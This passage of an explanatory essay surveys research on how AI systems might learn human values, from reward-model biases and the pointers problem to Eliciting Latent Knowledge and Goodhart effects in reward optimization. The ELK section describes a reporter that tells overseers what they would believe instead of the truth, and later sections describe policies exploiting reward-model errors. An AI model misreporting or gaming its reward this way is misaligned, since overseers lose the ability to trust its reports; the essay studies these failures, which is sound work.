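In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether such concepts help. They collected people's ratings of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, on ten scales including morality, honesty and loyalty. A simple learning program then chose actions and received the average human rating as its reward. The program was given only a table of how similar the actions were to each other, usually taken from a language model, and not the descriptions themselves. It predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions it had already tried. If it received a low rating for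 stealing candy, it would predict low ratings for similar actions.

After practicing on 25 actions, the program chose among the other 25. It generally did better when the language model's similarity judgments were closer to people's. Across language models, the correlation between this closeness and the program's average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. Closer judgments did not help with rating how difficult an action was, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it.

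The researchers also tried a table in which actions counted as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. With this table, the program chose about 594 immoral actions in 1,000 steps while learning about morality, compared with 38 when it used people's similarity judgments. When nine chatbots chose the actions themselves, the correlation between human-like similarity judgments and reward was only 0.10, partly because the chatbots made very few bad choices.

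Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful "although not sufficient". The program learned the average ratings that American internet users gave to short descriptions, and those ratings are what people say about values. The experiment therefore supports the claim that human-like concepts make people's stated judgments easier to learn, but it can't show whether those judgments match what the raters care about.

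### What reward models inherit

Pretraining can also give a reward model preferences that its raters never expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one had preferred "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

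Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, before any training on human ratings.

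They also calculated what reward would turn one language model into the other. Apart from a constant, it is proportional to

log(π_Llama(y | x) / π_Gemma(y | x))

where π is the probability a model gives to answer y after question x. Christian and colleagues weighted this by how likely the two models were to give the answer, so that tokens neither would ever choose could not dominate. They compared Llama and Gemma chatbots of different sizes in 21 pairs, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair.

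The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early in training but didn't close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they followed chatbots through training on human feedback.

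Reward models mostly learn to compare answers longer than one word, so these results probably show the models' defaults when the ratings give little guidance. Llama and Gemma had both learned to predict an enormous amount of human text, yet they led to different rankings of freedom and love. People also disagree about that ranking, and the study does not show which model is closer to any particular group. But developers who believe they are extracting human values from a pretrained model may partly be choosing values when they choose the model.

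### Values that a person never shows

Neither ratings nor choices cover most of what people care about, such as keeping scorpions out of the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest from a limited sample.

Statistical patterns can sometimes predict preferences that a person has never expressed. Spotify can recommend a band that someone has never heard because many other people have similar tastes. This works less well for personal situations with few close parallels, and it can't work for events that have never happened. The problem grows as a system becomes more powerful. A program that picks the next song only has to predict someone's taste in music, while one that could cause new kinds of catastrophe has to predict how people would judge them.

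De Font-Reaulx answers that a system can infer some values from others, because people value many things as means to something else, as Miriam values her flu shot. A system could therefore predict that people would hate a catastrophe nobody has imagined, because the catastrophe would destroy things they already care about.

An ordinary reward function leaves out these connections. A system that learns only that vaccination has a high reward for Miriam has no reason to expect her to also want a pill that prevents flu. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes recording why a person values something, for example in a diagram with arrows from each outcome to the outcomes the person expects it to affect.

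A pretrained language model has an advantage here because people often write down their reasons. It can explain why Miriam might want the pill even if it has never seen anyone choose one. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models given a user's choices usually followed the style of the preferred options instead of the value behind them. A chain of reasons also has to end in something the person values for its own sake, and it doesn't show how much they value that compared with other things. A system that knew Gloria wanted both independence and company would have little basis for predicting whether she would move in with her daughter.

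### Finding the right thing to read

If a language model represents Gloria's values, developers could try to read them from its activations, for instance with a probe. This approach depends most directly on the third premise, that accurate prediction requires representing the causes of behavior. Developers would also have to specify what they are looking for.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that taking human values from a model is hard even in theory. People mostly care about things they infer, such as that someone else is happy, and they want those things to actually be true. A woman may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though she will never find out. Her choices can't reveal how much she cares if nothing she does affects him.

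The friend's happiness is part of her picture of the world, and a system trying to help her has to find what it corresponds to in reality. This seems possible for some concepts, such as trees, which form such a clear pattern that even an alien would probably notice it. But if someone wants ghosts to be happy, there may be nothing in the world for the system to make happy. A system that adopts the person's picture of the world also adopts its mistakes, while a system that uses its own more accurate picture may find nothing in it that matches what the person cares about. Wentworth calls matching the two pictures the pointers problem.

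He gives an example of a system that learns from people's impressions instead. It shows people pictures from several possible worlds, and they rank the worlds by preference. They give low rankings to worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, but don't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The system infers that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news.

Language models may make the pointers problem easier, because they learn people's words and probably many of the concepts behind them. Developers can look for an internal state that responds to happiness without first defining happiness in terms of molecules. But people usually write that someone is happy when that person looks happy to them, so the state could track whether people look happy rather than whether they are happy. Researchers would have to find cases where the two differ to tell which one it tracks.

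### Two kinds of reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why training a system to report what a model contains might not solve this. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. One sequence could let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor needs information about the tampering.

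The developers then add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the thief has the diamond, it answers no.
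- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If the false picture is convincing, it answers yes.

In the training cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters have the same loss. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

Preferring the simpler reporter may not help either. The predictor might describe the room atom by atom, and translating that description could take a longer program than imitating a person who thinks in terms of diamonds and thieves. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could pass that test by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video.

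Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so their examples don't show that real networks learn human simulators. But researchers who read values from a language model also have to distinguish what is true from what people would believe. Suppose Gloria tells everyone that she likes living alone, and the neighbors believe her, but she is lonely. If people who read her story label the training data for a probe, the probe may find what the model represents about readers' beliefs instead of what it represents about Gloria's feelings. In the diamond example, researchers can at least open the vault and look. They have no such way to check what Gloria values, because they have to interpret anything she says or does.

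### Simulating reflection

Some plans aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. Developers could describe Gloria in detail to a language model, have it generate her thoughts as she learns the facts and considers objections, and use the conclusion it generates for her.

This route demands more of the model than the others. The model has to predict people over many steps in conditions that nobody has recorded, where the evidence for accurate prediction is weakest. To do this reliably, it would probably need to represent how values and reasons lead to conclusions. But a model that had learned only how people talk about values could produce a convincing imitation of that reasoning. For example, if most published stories about smokers who think hard about their habit end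 with them quitting, the model might predict that Nora would quit smoking, regardless of what she cares about.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution. People's preferences often change because they learn something, and in those cases a system could aim at what they would want with better information. A man who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless would want to stop if he knew the truth, and a system could predict this knowing little more than that he cares about his health.

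Other changes don't make a person better informed. Someone may take up an art form and come to love it, or adapt to oppressive conditions and stop wanting what they can't have. If Gloria could become either more devoted to her family or more independent, depending on which book she read first, simulating both reading orders would produce two different reflective Glorias. A perfect predictor could describe both, but someone would have to make a normative assumption about which one to follow or which influences count as reflection.

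### Searching for the highest score

Most of these methods will produce a score that is only approximately right. How much the errors matter depends on what kind they are and how hard a system searches for high scores.

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.95 with true value. Some models' moral ratings matched people's about this well in Dillion and colleagues' tests, so the figure is optimistic but not absurd. Write the score as

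U = V + X

where V is the true value of an option and X is the error. Let V follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X is also normal, has a mean of 0 and is independent of V, the correlation implies that its standard deviation is about 0.33. The average true value of options with a score of u is then

E[V | U = u] = 0.95² × u ≈ 0.90u

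An option that scores 4 is worth 3.6 on average, so about 90 percent of the apparent gain is real. This share stays the same however high the score is.

Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, let X follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that the correlation is still 0.95. The table shows the average true value of the options a system would select.

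| Options selected by score | True value with normal errors | True value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 400 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Top 1 in 125,000 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

A modest search works almost as well with heavy-tailed errors as with normal ones. In the larger search, the selected options score about 15 on average, but nearly all of that is error. Their average value is barely above 0, the average for options chosen at random.

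Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain in true value falls to zero in the limit if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. If the errors are independent and their tail is light enough, true value rises without limit, provided that the value of the available options has no upper bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

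Developers who train chatbots with a reward model usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores have a heavy upper tail. A model could behave normally almost all the time but rarely give an answer that the reward model scores far too highly. If it gives answers that score above t with probability c/t, these answers add at least c to its average score. As t grows, the penalty for this change shrinks to zero.

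Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were close to a normal distribution. This suggests that its errors have light tails, though the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Even if a score's errors have light tails, selecting the highest scores can fail to find the best options when the errors depend on the true value. Suppose a score is exactly right for very good and very bad options, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to options worth no more than 1, so the average true value of the selected options stays below 1 however high their scores are. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models probably do depend on the true value, and suggest that this explains an earlier finding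 that training too hard on a reward model makes answers worse.

A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence about the cases a powerful search will find. If a language model has learned how people talk about values, its errors are unlikely to be independent of true value. A persuasive plan to empty Gloria's bank account could score highly because it uses the right words about family.

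### When imperfect values are good enough

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a response to Wentworth, says that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimize. That seems right for a system that searches a vast number of plans and carries out the best one without review, but too pessimistic for more limited uses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider learned rewards reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People usually know how to trade price against quality or time against comfort here, and the system's limited reach limits the damage it can do. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a reward model to fail outside the context in which people gave the ratings. For example, a score for how well an answer follows instructions is a poor guide to what would be good for the user's life.

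An imperfect account of Gloria's values could therefore be good enough for a model to suggest three birthday presents for her grandson, since she can reject all three and a mistake would do little harm. It would not be good enough for the model to decide on its own whether to sell her house.

For systems with a wider role, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose following norms that suit the system's social role and that the people affected have worked out and agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would act as a good assistant does, by admitting when it is unsure what someone wants, helping with a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, and refusing to harm other people for its user.

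They argue in part that preferences are an unstable target. Preferences change over time and across situations, and other people influence them, so a system needs a further standard to decide which ones to serve. They also point out that developers already rely on norms more than they admit. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness are judging them by a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves.

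People also disagree about values. Training on many people's ratings works like a vote, so a majority who don't notice a demeaning remark can outvote the people it demeans. Combining everyone's preferences properly would require a common scale for how much different people want things, and there is no agreed scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people with different values to find it easier to agree on limits for each kind of system than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

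Norms also suit language models, which learn from text. People state norms openly, argue about them and criticize those who break them, so what they write about values is more direct evidence of a community's norms than of one person's private wishes. But a model can explain a norm well and fail to notice when it applies, as the chatbots did with the servants who held up the canopy. Some norms are also oppressive, and people may not agree on better ones. Where people don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would agree to if they negotiated. To find those norms, a system would again have to predict what people would do in a situation that nobody has observed.

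A norm can still protect someone whose values the system has misjudged. Gloria's assistant can stop the con artist by always checking with her and a person she trusts before sending $5,000 to a stranger. It doesn't need to know how she weighs her grandson against her savings to do this, but it would need to know that to help her write her will.
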